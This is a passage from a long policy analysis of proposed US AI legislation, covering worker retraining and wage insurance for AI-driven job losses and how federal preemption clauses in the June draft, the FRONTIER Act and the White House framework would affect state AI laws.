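Together, the sections on labor data and adjustment assistance would authorize $53.5 million over five years, or about $11 million a year. The same draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Obernolte's office.

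### Retraining

The White House's March framework recommends that Congress use "non-regulatory methods" to add AI training to existing education, apprenticeship and worker-support programs, and that it expand research into how AI changes the tasks people do. The framework doesn't propose a new benefit for people who lose their jobs.

The June draft's training sections also focus on teaching people about AI, through scholarships, grants for school lessons on AI, and up to eight "Centers of AI Excellence" at community colleges and technical schools. These could help a 19-year-old choosing a course, but the draft doesn't provide income during retraining, which a 52-year-old claims processor with a mortgage is more likely to need.

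The draft would do a little more for that worker through programs that already exist. States and local workforce boards keep lists of occupations in demand, which help determine where federal training money goes. For five years they would have to consider the new AI forecasts when updating those lists. If the forecasts were accurate, fewer people would retrain for jobs that were about to disappear.

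Even well-aimed retraining has a mixed record. In a federal experiment at 28 local employment agencies, researchers randomly offered some job seekers money for training on top of job-search help and counseling. The offer made no clear difference to their earnings over 30 months. Programs that screen applicants and train them for jobs in one industry have done better, producing substantial and lasting earnings gains in randomized trials. Congress would therefore get more from expanding such programs than from spending more on training in general.

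### Taxes, funds and income support

The June draft would fund a $1 million study of a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program" but would not compensate anyone. The study would draw on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the lapsed program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. It would examine how to decide quickly who qualifies, what evidence to require, and whether workers should apply individually or as a group. Obernolte's office describes the study as due within 12 months, but the draft only requires the department to arrange it by then and allows two years for publication.

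A separate report, due within 18 months, would list options, including better unemployment insurance, benefits that follow workers between jobs, and wage insurance. If the draft became law in July 2027, the report would be due by January 2029 and the study by July 2029. Congress would then have to pass another law before any worker received a payment.

Wage insurance gives a sense of what such a payment might cost. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid some workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A worker whose pay fell from $48,000 a year to $38,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Paying the maximum to every worker affected would cost about $1.4 billion, roughly 27 times what the draft would spend on labor data and adjustment assistance combined.

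Several proposals would raise money from companies that profit from AI. In 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed that AI companies pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" to support workers and infrastructure. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with technology. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI's growth. These are policy plans rather than developed legislation, and they leave many details about rates and payments to Congress.

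A robot tax would be the hardest to run, because the government would need to know how many workers each company had replaced. New York employers have not reported a single case on a form that asks about this, even though answering "yes" costs them nothing. If a "yes" raised their taxes, they would have even more reason to attribute job cuts to something else. A levy on AI developers' revenue would avoid this problem, but it would apply equally to revenue from a tool that helps nurses and a tool that replaces clerks.

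Aid for workers creates the opposite incentive. If wage insurance covered only job losses caused by AI, workers would look for evidence that AI caused theirs, and an employer that paid nothing toward the benefit would have less reason to dispute that evidence. Basing wage insurance on lost income alone would be simpler, because nobody would have to prove the cause.

### Slowing automation

A New York bill, the "automation displacement protection act", would go much further than any of the disclosure rules. As National Law Review described it in May, the bill would require businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state to give notice before AI or other automation eliminated jobs, listing the tasks involved and the system's supplier. Affected workers would then get a 90-day transition with continued work or equivalent pay, or a place in a retraining program. Employers could owe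 up to $10,000 a day for willful violations and lose state grants and tax incentives for five years.

If the insurer's 240 workers each earned $60,000 a year, paying them for 90 days would cost about $3.6 million, or a quarter of the $14.4 million in wages the insurer would otherwise save in the first year. It would probably still automate the work, though somewhat later, and the workers would gain three months to look for other jobs. The cost would give employers a strong reason to deny that AI was responsible for the layoffs, but the required list of tasks and suppliers would make a false denial easier to disprove.

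Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt construction of new data centers until national safeguards were in place, including protections for workers. A halt might slow the spread of AI by limiting computing power, but it wouldn't stop an employer from replacing staff with an existing model. It would also delay uses of AI that don't threaten jobs.

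### Duties for developers, information about workers

The federal proposals are much stricter about catastrophic risk than about job loss. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that failed to report a critical safety incident on time could owe up to $1 million a day, and the commerce secretary could suspend a dangerous model. A good-faith estimate would satisfy the June draft's layoff rule. The Clarity Act has no fine, and the June draft's data-sharing program is voluntary.

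Part of this difference makes sense. Laying people off is usually legal, and an official who could suspend any model that replaced workers would have power over a lot of useful software. Job loss also leaves more time to respond than a cyberattack does. These are reasons not to let officials stop automation, but they don't justify letting a company ignore a question about it. A modest fine for failing to report would improve the data without preventing layoffs.

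Obernolte and Trahan dropped the workforce title when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The narrower bill avoids labor policy disputes that could delay the safety rules, but it omits the layoff statement and the forecasts. The Clarity Act remains a separate bill, which the Senate referred to its labor committee in November 2025. Each bill will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes it first.

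## How preemption clauses decide which state laws survive

Congress could attach very different preemption clauses to the same safety rules. Under one clause, California would lose both its frontier law and its rules on training data, while under another it might keep both. The result depends on four parts of the clause:

- the trigger words, which set how closely a state law must be connected with the federal subject
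- the activity covered, such as developing AI models
- the savings clause
- the duration

Whether a preemption clause reaches a state law depends first on the clause's trigger words and the activity it covers. A law that falls outside them survives the clause, whether or not the savings clause mentions it.

### From "relating to" to "expressly regulates"

"Relating to" is the broadest common trigger. As Bullock explains, it covers any state law with a "connection with" or "reference to" the federal subject. The Airline Deregulation Act uses this trigger, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the act stopped states from using ordinary consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, because the advertisements related to prices.

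"Expressly regulates" is much narrower. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 uses it to displace state laws on commercial email, and a court applying it checks whether the state law names that subject. The June draft uses "specifically regulating", which falls between these two. Bullock found no existing preemption statute that uses this phrase, so courts have no firm precedent for interpreting it.

Suppose Congress preempted state laws on AI development, and a state had three laws that might qualify:

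| State law | "Relating to" | "Specifically regulating" | "Expressly regulates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days of safety tests before anyone releases an AI model | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| The same tests for "software that generates text from statistical patterns" | Falls | Probably falls | Probably survives |
| A ban on false advertising, used against a developer that lied about its training data | Might fall | Survives | Survives |

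The second law never mentions AI, but it has the same effect as the first. Whether it survives depends on whether judges look at a law's wording or at what it makes companies do.

### Why rewording a law may not save it

The Supreme Court looked at a law's effect in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). A California law required slaughterhouses to immediately and humanely kill animals that arrived unable to walk, and banned them from selling the meat. Federal rules allowed a slaughterhouse to hold a pig that couldn't walk for inspection and process it for food if it passed. A meat industry group sued because the Federal Meat Inspection Act sets a federal ceiling.

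California argued that its ban on selling the meat regulated sales rather than slaughterhouses. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" because a company that can't sell the meat has to stop producing it. If the ban escaped preemption, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by writing it as a ban on sales.

A state might try the same thing with AI by forbidding anyone to sell a chatbot unless its developer had tested the model for biological risks for 30 days. The law would mention only sales, but developers would have to change what they did before release. A federal clause on model development would probably block the law under the reasoning in *National Meat*.

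However, the meat statute covers state requirements "with respect to" slaughterhouse operations, which is broader than "specifically regulating". A state could argue that the word "specifically" protects laws that affect development only indirectly. Bullock accepts that the statutes in the leading cases have broader preemption wording but still expects courts to apply a similar test, to stop states from escaping preemption through clever drafting.

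Under *National Meat*, some outright bans may also survive preemption. The Court distinguished California's law from state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which determine what animals reach a slaughterhouse, not how it handles them. An AI equivalent would be a law forbidding employers to use AI to decide whom to dismiss. Preemption could therefore leave states free to ban a use of AI but not to require a safer model for it. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) calls a ban on AI in employment a blunt and unlikely step.

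### The June draft and the word "model"

The June draft's preemption clause covers any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before deploying a model, including setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The savings clause preserves laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model.

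The sponsors read this clause narrowly. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* describes the draft as turning the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into national standards. Beyond those, it names only two laws that the draft would preempt, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the part of SB 942 that requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their products generate. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who helped release the draft, said it preserved states' ability to protect children.

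Bullock thinks a court would probably read the clause more broadly. The clause would probably block any law that works mainly by regulating development, or that companies can realistically comply with only by changing how they develop models, even if the law claims to regulate deployment. Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly block AB 2013, Colorado's SB 189 on automated decisions, some California privacy regulations, and TRAIGA, a Texas law that bans developing AI systems for certain harmful purposes. It might also block child-safety laws for chatbots.

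The Substack rebuttal *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* objects that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft refers to developing an AI *model*. The draft defines a model as the weights produced by training. Companies release perhaps dozens of significant new frontier models a year, but people build hundreds of thousands of AI systems, such as chatbots and hiring tools, on top of models. Most state AI laws regulate those systems, so a state law on "developers" often covers companies that never train a model.

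The rebuttal is persuasive about Colorado's law. SB 189 regulates technology that helps make decisions about people, and most of the companies it covers don't train models. A court might protect the few that do without striking down the rest of the law. The rebuttal also makes a good point about TRAIGA, which forbids the state attorney general to seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Texas can therefore punish someone who builds a system for making child sexual abuse material only if they also release it. This makes TRAIGA look more like a law on released products than a law on development, although its ban covers both development and release.

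But the distinction between models and systems doesn't settle every case. The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive* describes a duty to summarize the data developers used to train an AI "system or service", which is the wording of AB 2013. Trahan's office lists AB 2013 as preempted despite that wording, and the rebuttal accepts that parts of the law arguably regulate model development. The sponsors' inclusion of SB 942 is even harder to reconcile with a narrow reading, because a watermark is part of what a product generates after release.

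### A chatbot rule that requires retraining

The disagreement is sharpest over rules that a company can satisfy only by changing a model's weights. ARI argues that most rules on bias, child safety and the copying of artists' voices are of this kind, because a company that only offers someone else's model to the public can't retrain it. According to the rebuttal, such a company has many other tools, including output filters, instructions to the model, age checks and human review.

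Those tools may not be enough if the rule is strict. Suppose a state prohibits a companion chatbot from encouraging self-harm in more than 10 of every million conversations. One company's model does so in 1,000 per million, and its filter catches 95% of these, so 50 reach users. If the company can't improve the filter, it has to change the model. If retraining cut the 1,000 cases to 200, the filter would let through 10, which is within the limit.

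This rule doesn't mention training, but under Bullock's test it might regulate development. If someone then invented a filter that caught 99% of the harmful conversations, the company could comply without retraining, and the argument for preemption would be much weaker. Whether the law survives could therefore change as filters improve. A limit of 100 per million would have been safe from the start.

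According to the rebuttal, a court would probably not treat even a rule that forced retraining as "specifically" regulating model development. The savings clause helps the state because it preserves laws on how companies offer AI products, and the rule covers conversations after release. The developer would rely on *National Meat*. Neither argument is clearly stronger, so the result is uncertain.

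Existing chatbot laws are less likely to be preempted. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act requires disclosures, procedures for suicidal users and protections for children, which an operator can provide without retraining the model. It also exempts model developers from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the law. Samp and colleagues expect laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to remain unaffected. Bullock worries more that preemption would block laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when more capable models might lead legislators to demand changes to the models themselves.

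Companies also retrain models already in use, and they do this after they deploy the old version but before they deploy the new one. A state could require a developer to fix a dangerous chatbot within 30 days of learning about the problem and argue that this duty arises after deployment. The developer would reply that fixing the chatbot means developing a new model. Congress could prevent this dispute by specifying how the clause applies to updates.

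### Does the FRONTIER Act reach existing laws?

Under section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, a state may not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and what their tests found
- undergoing outside audits or assessments of those risks, or getting approval to develop or release a model
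- reporting safety incidents to a government

The section plainly blocks future laws in these areas. Its effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which already exist, is less clear because the bill doesn't define "new". If the word refers to time, states can't add obligations after the bill becomes law, but California can keep enforcing SB 53. If it refers to content, a state can enforce duties that match the federal ones but not extra ones. For example, it could require incident reports within 72 hours, as the bill does, but not within 48.

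The sponsors intended the clause to reach existing laws. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office says it is aimed at closely related state statutes and names all three. But a summary isn't part of the law, and courts try to give every word in a statute some effect. If section 9 covered existing state obligations in these areas too, the word "new" would add nothing. The June draft also barred states from "continuing in effect" the laws it covered, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and section 9 omits those words.

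Developers could reasonably answer that if section 9 covered only future laws, the ban on enforcing them would add little to the ban on adopting them. The text seems to favor California slightly, while the sponsors' purpose favors the developers. Section 9 clearly covers new laws and might also cover existing ones.

Even if a court took "new" to refer to timing, some cases would be hard to decide. Illinois's audits, for example, don't begin until 2028. If the FRONTIER Act became law in July 2027, the court would have to decide whether an obligation that Illinois had enacted but not yet applied was new. Congress could avoid these problems by deleting "new" or adding a cutoff date.

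### What section 9 leaves to the states

Section 9 covers disclosure, outside assessment and reporting, but apparently not safety measures themselves. A state could probably still require developers to be able to shut down their models, as California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have done, or to protect model weights from theft. But it couldn't make them publish their shutdown plans or hire an auditor to test the controls. SB 53's whistleblower protections should also survive, because they restrict how companies treat employees and don't require them to disclose anything.

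The savings clause preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, laws protecting minors from AI, and rules on state governments' own use of AI. It also preserves laws on the use and deployment of AI if they impose no obligations on developers regarding training, testing or release. This condition probably doesn't forbid states to regulate training, though a developer might argue that it does, because a condition on an exception doesn't normally extend the ban. A state rule that made developers retrain chatbots to protect adults would not fit this exception, but it wouldn't need to, because it doesn't concern disclosure, audits or incident reports.

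Section 9 may be too broad in one respect. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The text supports this concern, because its area on incident reporting includes any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", even if the risk isn't catastrophic and the model isn't a frontier model. Suppose a state required companies that make AI for reading X-rays to report safety failures that led to missed tumors. Five missed tumors would be far from a catastrophe under the bill, but section 9 might still block the law. A developer could cite the words "AI model" to argue that it does, and the state could answer with the area's title, "Frontier AI incident reporting". Limiting the area to catastrophic risks would remove the doubt.

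### How long a clause lasts

Section 9 has no sunset, and ARI complains that it would take effect immediately, even though the federal system of private verifiers would take years to set up. If the bill became law in July 2027 and applied to existing laws, California would have to stop enforcing its safety plan requirement at once, but the federal requirement wouldn't begin until July 2028.

Some states might take longer than the June draft's three years to recover their authority. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. If the draft became law in July 2027, preemption would end in July 2030, but the next regular session would not begin until January 2031. Texas might want to pass a law in 2029 that would take effect when preemption ended.

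A court would probably read the draft as protecting developers from state rules for three years, while letting Texas pass a law during that time that takes effect afterward. The draft's ban on "establishing" such laws seems to forbid this, but under the Constitution Congress can't directly order a state legislature to pass a law or not to pass one. For that reason, the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that stopped states from legalizing sports betting in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018).

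### The White House's three categories

The White House framework recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". According to CSET, it would close three areas to the states:

- AI development
- the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it
- developers' liability when someone else uses their models unlawfully

The framework would let states keep laws of general applicability, zoning laws and some laws on the use of AI. It has an explicit exception for state laws protecting children but, CSET notes, none for laws on deepfakes.

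The category covering otherwise lawful activities could be the broadest of the three. An employer may lawfully reject a job applicant after glancing at a résumé. If a state required an audit only when software rejected the applicant, it would be burdening AI for something a person could do freely. CSET asks whether the category covers AI decisions in employment and health care, and the framework leaves this unclear. A broad reading would block many laws on the use of AI that the June draft explicitly preserves.

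"Undue burdens" is also a vague test for preemption. A $20,000 audit might be trivial for Google but ruinous for a company with three employees, so a court would need to know whose burden counts. It would also have to weigh the burden against the law's benefits, a judgment that legislatures usually make. Congress could adopt the framework's goals without this phrase by listing the laws it considers too burdensome.

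### Six state laws under three clauses

The table treats the three categories in the White House framework as if Congress had enacted them. "Clear" means the text leaves little room for argument, "likely" means one side has the better argument, and "uncertain" means a court could reasonably rule for either side.

| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Likely falls: it regulates testing and release decisions | Uncertain: depends on "new" | Likely falls: it regulates development |
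| California's AB 2013 | Likely falls: it concerns training, and the sponsors list it | Likely survives: its purpose isn't to reveal catastrophic risk | Likely falls: it concerns training |
| Texas's TRAIGA | Uncertain: it bans developing some systems but allows penalties only after deployment | Clear survival: it is outside the three areas | Uncertain: it regulates development but partly protects children |
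| Idaho's chatbot law | Likely survives: operators can comply without retraining | Clear survival: it doesn't regulate the three areas and mostly protects minors | Likely survives: child-safety exception |
| Connecticut's layoff notice | Clear survival: it regulates employers | Clear survival: it is outside the three areas | Uncertain: it burdens lawful layoffs because of AI |
| Negligence suit against a developer | Clear survival: the draft saves common-law remedies | Likely survives: negligence law is general | Likely falls if a criminal misused the model; otherwise likely survives |

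Even the June draft doesn't clearly displace SB 53, although both sides of the argument expect it to. Some of the law's duties arise after a model's release. For example, a developer whose public model causes an accident must report it to California, and the state could argue that reporting is an activity "after the deployment" of a model. A court would probably preserve the reporting duty only if it were willing to separate that duty from the rest of the law.

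Connecticut's layoff notice covers other technological change as well as AI, so it is harder to argue that the state is singling out AI. That might make the notice less vulnerable under the White House categories than one that covered only AI.

The phrase "generally applicable" could also cause years of litigation. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found no case that did much to clarify its meaning for AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, forbids using any technology to copy a musician's voice without permission, so its wording is general. But Tennessee passed it in 2024 because AI had made such copies much more accurate. A court would probably let the law stand if it looked at the text, but might not if it looked at the purpose.

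Negligence law is a much clearer example of general law, since people use it to sue drivers and doctors as well as AI companies. It would probably survive under the FRONTIER Act, but this isn't certain because the bill, unlike the June draft, doesn't mention common-law remedies. Suppose victims of a cyberattack argued that a careful developer would have hired an outside auditor. If they won, other developers would have good reason to do the same, and a defendant could call the verdict a state "requirement" about audits. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but the FRONTIER Act's exception for general laws makes the argument weaker here.

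A savings clause also doesn't rule out conflict preemption, which can block a state law that interferes with a federal ceiling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption*. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued over a 1987 car that had no airbag. The federal car-safety statute explicitly preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court still blocked the claim because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems. If the Commerce Department gave AI developers a similar choice of safeguards, a lawsuit demanding one of them might fail for the same reason.

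Congress could settle many of these cases by naming the laws it means to displace. Bullock suggests that if the sponsors want to replace only the state frontier laws, a clarifying amendment would win over many of the draft's opponents. Congress could combine a short list with a ban on substantially similar laws, so that California couldn't evade preemption by repealing SB 53 and passing a near copy. It could also list laws it wants to preserve, such as TRAIGA. Congress was also weighing a federal floor in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor would make most of this drafting unnecessary.

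## What the federal government offers in exchange for state authority

A preemption clause takes authority away from the states, so its effect depends largely on what Congress puts in place of state law. Proposals since 2025 range from banning state AI laws without setting federal rules to setting federal rules that states could exceed.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What would replace them |
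|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most laws regulating AI | Nothing |
| June 2026 draft | Laws on developing any AI model, for three years | Safety rules for frontier developers only |
| Anthropic's October draft | Some state laws | Safety rules weaker than the FRONTIER Act's |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Federal rules on the same subjects |
| Blackburn's draft | Laws that conflict with its own rules | Federal rules alongside most state ones |
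| Trahan's November revisions; SAFE AI Act | None that are merely stricter | A federal floor |

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill. Section 43201(c), a ten-year moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, and would have imposed no federal duties on companies in return.

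Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Every provision of such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. A state that accepted a share of $500 million in new money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, judged that a moratorium would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to.

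On June 29 Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including laws to protect children online and to stop the copying of artists' voices. The exemption applied only if a law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A child-safety law that forced a company to redesign its chatbot might have failed that test, so the exemption could have protected very little. Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day and proposed deleting the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

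*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection of a decade-long moratorium. It was, but the margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption itself. Cruz also voted to delete the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed. A senator who would have accepted a shorter pause, or preemption paired with federal rules, had no reason to vote to keep a provision that was about to lose.

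### The defense bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it often carries provisions that couldn't pass alone. Trump publicly urged Congress to adopt a single federal standard. But members of both parties opposed the plan, and leaders dropped it in early December.

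On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and deny some remaining broadband money to states that had them. It directed other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants.

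The funding conditions are legally weak. Congress may attach conditions to a grant, but they must be clear when a state accepts the money and related to the program's purpose. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, so a state that lost money because of its AI law would have a strong case. It might still soften the law rather than spend years in court without the money.

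The Justice Department's best-known case under this policy is xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the department joined in April 2026. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In May, before the court had ruled on that argument, Colorado replaced the law with the narrower SB 189.

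Colorado's retreat suggests that a lawsuit can change a state's law without a judgment, although businesses and the governor had already been pressing for changes. The case did not test the argument about interstate commerce, and it concerned bias rather than catastrophic risk. The task force does not appear to have won a ruling against any state frontier law. California's SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined how the state was carrying it out.

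### What *Murphy* and *Ross* allow

The Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) limits how Congress can preempt state AI laws, and its decision in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes those laws harder to overturn in court when Congress hasn't acted.

In *Murphy*, the sports-betting case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order a state legislature to keep a ban in place. Congress can still preempt state law, but only through a provision best read as regulating private people or companies rather than the states.

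The wording of a preemption clause doesn't determine whether it regulates private actors or commands states. The Airline Deregulation Act is phrased as a ban on state laws, but the Court explained in *Murphy* that it gives airlines a right to set prices and routes subject only to federal constraints. The FRONTIER Act should also count as regulating private actors, because it sets rules for developers and protects them from additional state rules on the same subjects.

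The House moratorium was more vulnerable to legal challenge because it placed no federal constraints on AI companies. Its defenders could argue that it gave those companies a federal right to operate free of state regulation, but the right in the airline case came with federal constraints. No court has decided whether Congress can preempt state law by granting such a right alone. Cruz's version avoided the problem because a state could have refused the grant and kept its laws. If Congress tried a moratorium again, it could reduce the risk by phrasing the clause as a right of developers and including some federal duties.

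*Ross* concerned a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California produces little pork, so the cost fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. Pork producers argued that the Constitution bars a state from controlling business beyond its borders, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it changes what companies do in other states.

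This weakens the most obvious challenge to state frontier laws. New York's RAISE Act will affect how a California company writes its safety plan, but it treats that company the same as a developer in Manhattan. A law that favored local developers would be much easier to attack. *Ross* also left some room to argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, but that argument would be weak against a requirement to publish a safety plan.

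*Ross* doesn't protect state laws from Congress, which has broad power over interstate commerce. Because of the ruling, though, anyone who wants to displace the frontier laws will probably have to persuade Congress to do it, and members can then ask for something in return.

### Replacing state laws with weaker rules

A federal law can include real safety rules and still be a bad exchange if it takes away more than it provides. The June draft had this problem because its strong safety duties applied only to developers of frontier models, while its preemption clause covered the development of *any* AI model. If a state had wanted the developer of a small model for reading X-rays to test it on patients of different ages before release, the clause would probably have blocked that rule for three years.

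Bullock judged the draft harmful on balance for this reason. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but did not think it justified preemption. Both wanted a federal law but thought this one took too much authority from the states.

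Anthropic's draft, leaked in October, seems to offer a worse exchange. Hashim (2026) considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and argues that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. This is plausible because the government would first have to prove to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, though The Next Web reported that Anthropic planned to rewrite that part because it was "not precise enough".

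Hashim also objects that passing a weak law could prevent a stronger one. Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after legislating on it. If the weak law also stops states from acting, nobody is likely to improve the rules for years.

### One-to-one preemption

The FRONTIER Act tries to take authority from states only where it sets federal rules. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a clause that "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". This approach is often called one-to-one preemption. If Congress requires incident reports, for example, states lose the power to require their own, but they keep their authority over subjects on which Congress has no rule.

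This change won over some critics. King reports that Bullock, after rejecting the June draft, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

The July text would preempt state laws on the subjects it covers, even for companies that its own requirements don't reach. For example, a developer might have trained a frontier model, earn $600 million a year and have spent $900 million on AI over the past three years. California's SB 53 would require it to publish a safety framework, because its annual revenue is above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the developer's AI spending is below $1 billion. If the act displaced SB 53, this developer would have no duty to publish a framework, and no state could pass a new law requiring one.

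Congress could fix this by preempting a state duty only for companies that have the corresponding federal duty. California could then keep applying its framework rule to the developer in this example but not to OpenAI, which would follow the federal one. Developers might complain that their obligations would change whenever they crossed a threshold, but the bill's three levels already have that effect.

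A harder problem is deciding how good the federal rule has to be. A one-page federal form would technically match a state requirement to file a detailed report. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would therefore allow preemption only if the federal law met minimum conditions, including mandatory federal safety standards and substantive testing of frontier models before release. Even then, preemption would cover only the functions Congress expressly took over, and courts would resolve any doubt in the states' favor.

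ARI would also have the government do the verification at first, because there is no market of private verifiers yet. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on licensed private firms from the start. By ARI's standard, then, the July text matches the states' functions but doesn't offer enough to justify displacing them.

### Preempting only conflicting laws

Blackburn, who had abandoned the five-year compromise, released a draft of a national AI law in March 2026. CSET reads the draft as preempting state laws only where they conflict with its protections. A state rule that adds to a federal one usually doesn't conflict with it. If federal law required developers to keep safety records for five years and Illinois required seven, a developer could obey both by keeping them for seven.

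Conflicts are harder to identify when Congress has made a compromise. Suppose a federal law lets developers keep the results of biological tests secret to avoid helping terrorists, and a state requires them to publish the results. A developer could comply with both by publishing, because the federal law only permits secrecy. A court might still find a conflict, on the theory that Congress deliberately balanced openness against security.

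Other federal laws deal with this uncertainty in their text. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which protects people who use debit cards, preempts only inconsistent state laws, and a state law isn't inconsistent under the Act if it gives consumers greater protection. A similar sentence would make Blackburn's approach work much like a floor, a federal minimum that states can exceed. Lawmakers would need to define "greater protection", since publishing biological test results, for example, might inform the public better and also make an attack easier.

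### Two proposals for a floor

Two House proposals from November 2026, the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act, would let states go further than the federal rules. Trahan's revisions would make the FRONTIER Act's standards a minimum for state rules instead of a maximum, and would add the power to order fixes.

Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced a bill that would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. It would impose civil penalties and give the government "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs said the proposal would empower states to adopt stronger protections. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" and brings in outsiders to check companies' work. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking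 advice on the text.

Maloy's wording is slightly weaker than Jacobs's. A bill could let Utah regulate chatbots for children, as the FRONTIER Act does, while still barring stricter state rules on catastrophic risk. To create a floor, it must preserve stricter state laws on the *same* subjects as the federal rules.

Replacing the July bill's ceiling with a floor would at first change less than the people arguing over it suggest, because a company that followed the federal rules would already do most of what the three states require. The choice matters mainly for laws that states haven't passed yet.

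Developers would lose little from a federal floor unless states later demanded much more of them. States would lose little from a ceiling as long as the federal rules proved adequate, but it can fail in three ways even if those rules look adequate when Congress passes them.

### When state law ends before federal duties begin

If the July text displaced existing state laws on enactment, nobody would have a legal duty to publish a safety framework until the federal duty began a year later. OpenAI released major models in July, September and November 2026. At that pace, it would release about six during that year.

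The gap could last longer for duties that depend on the new under secretary. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, unlike other under secretaries of commerce. Skipping confirmation might save several months, but the official would still need staff and money to write three sets of regulations within 180 days, and federal agencies often miss such deadlines. If the rules for licensing verifiers came two years late, the largest developers would have no verifiers until then, and states couldn't require substitutes.

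ARI argues that states should keep full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong framework. A bill could easily do this by starting preemption on each subject only when the federal regulations are in force and the company has to comply with them. California could enforce its framework rule until the federal one applied, and Illinois could continue its audits until federal audits began.

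The federal law on toxic chemicals has worked partly this way since Congress revised it in 2016. An existing state restriction on a chemical generally stays in force until the Environmental Protection Agency makes its own final decision on that chemical.

This remedy also improves developers' incentives. Under the July text, a developer that dislikes regulation benefits when the Commerce Department is slow to finish the federal rules. If state laws stayed in force until those rules were ready, developers that wanted a single national standard would press the department to finish.

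### If courts strike down the disclosure duties

Courts could also strike down the federal duties after they take effect. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and the FRONTIER Act would require companies to publish a good deal of information.

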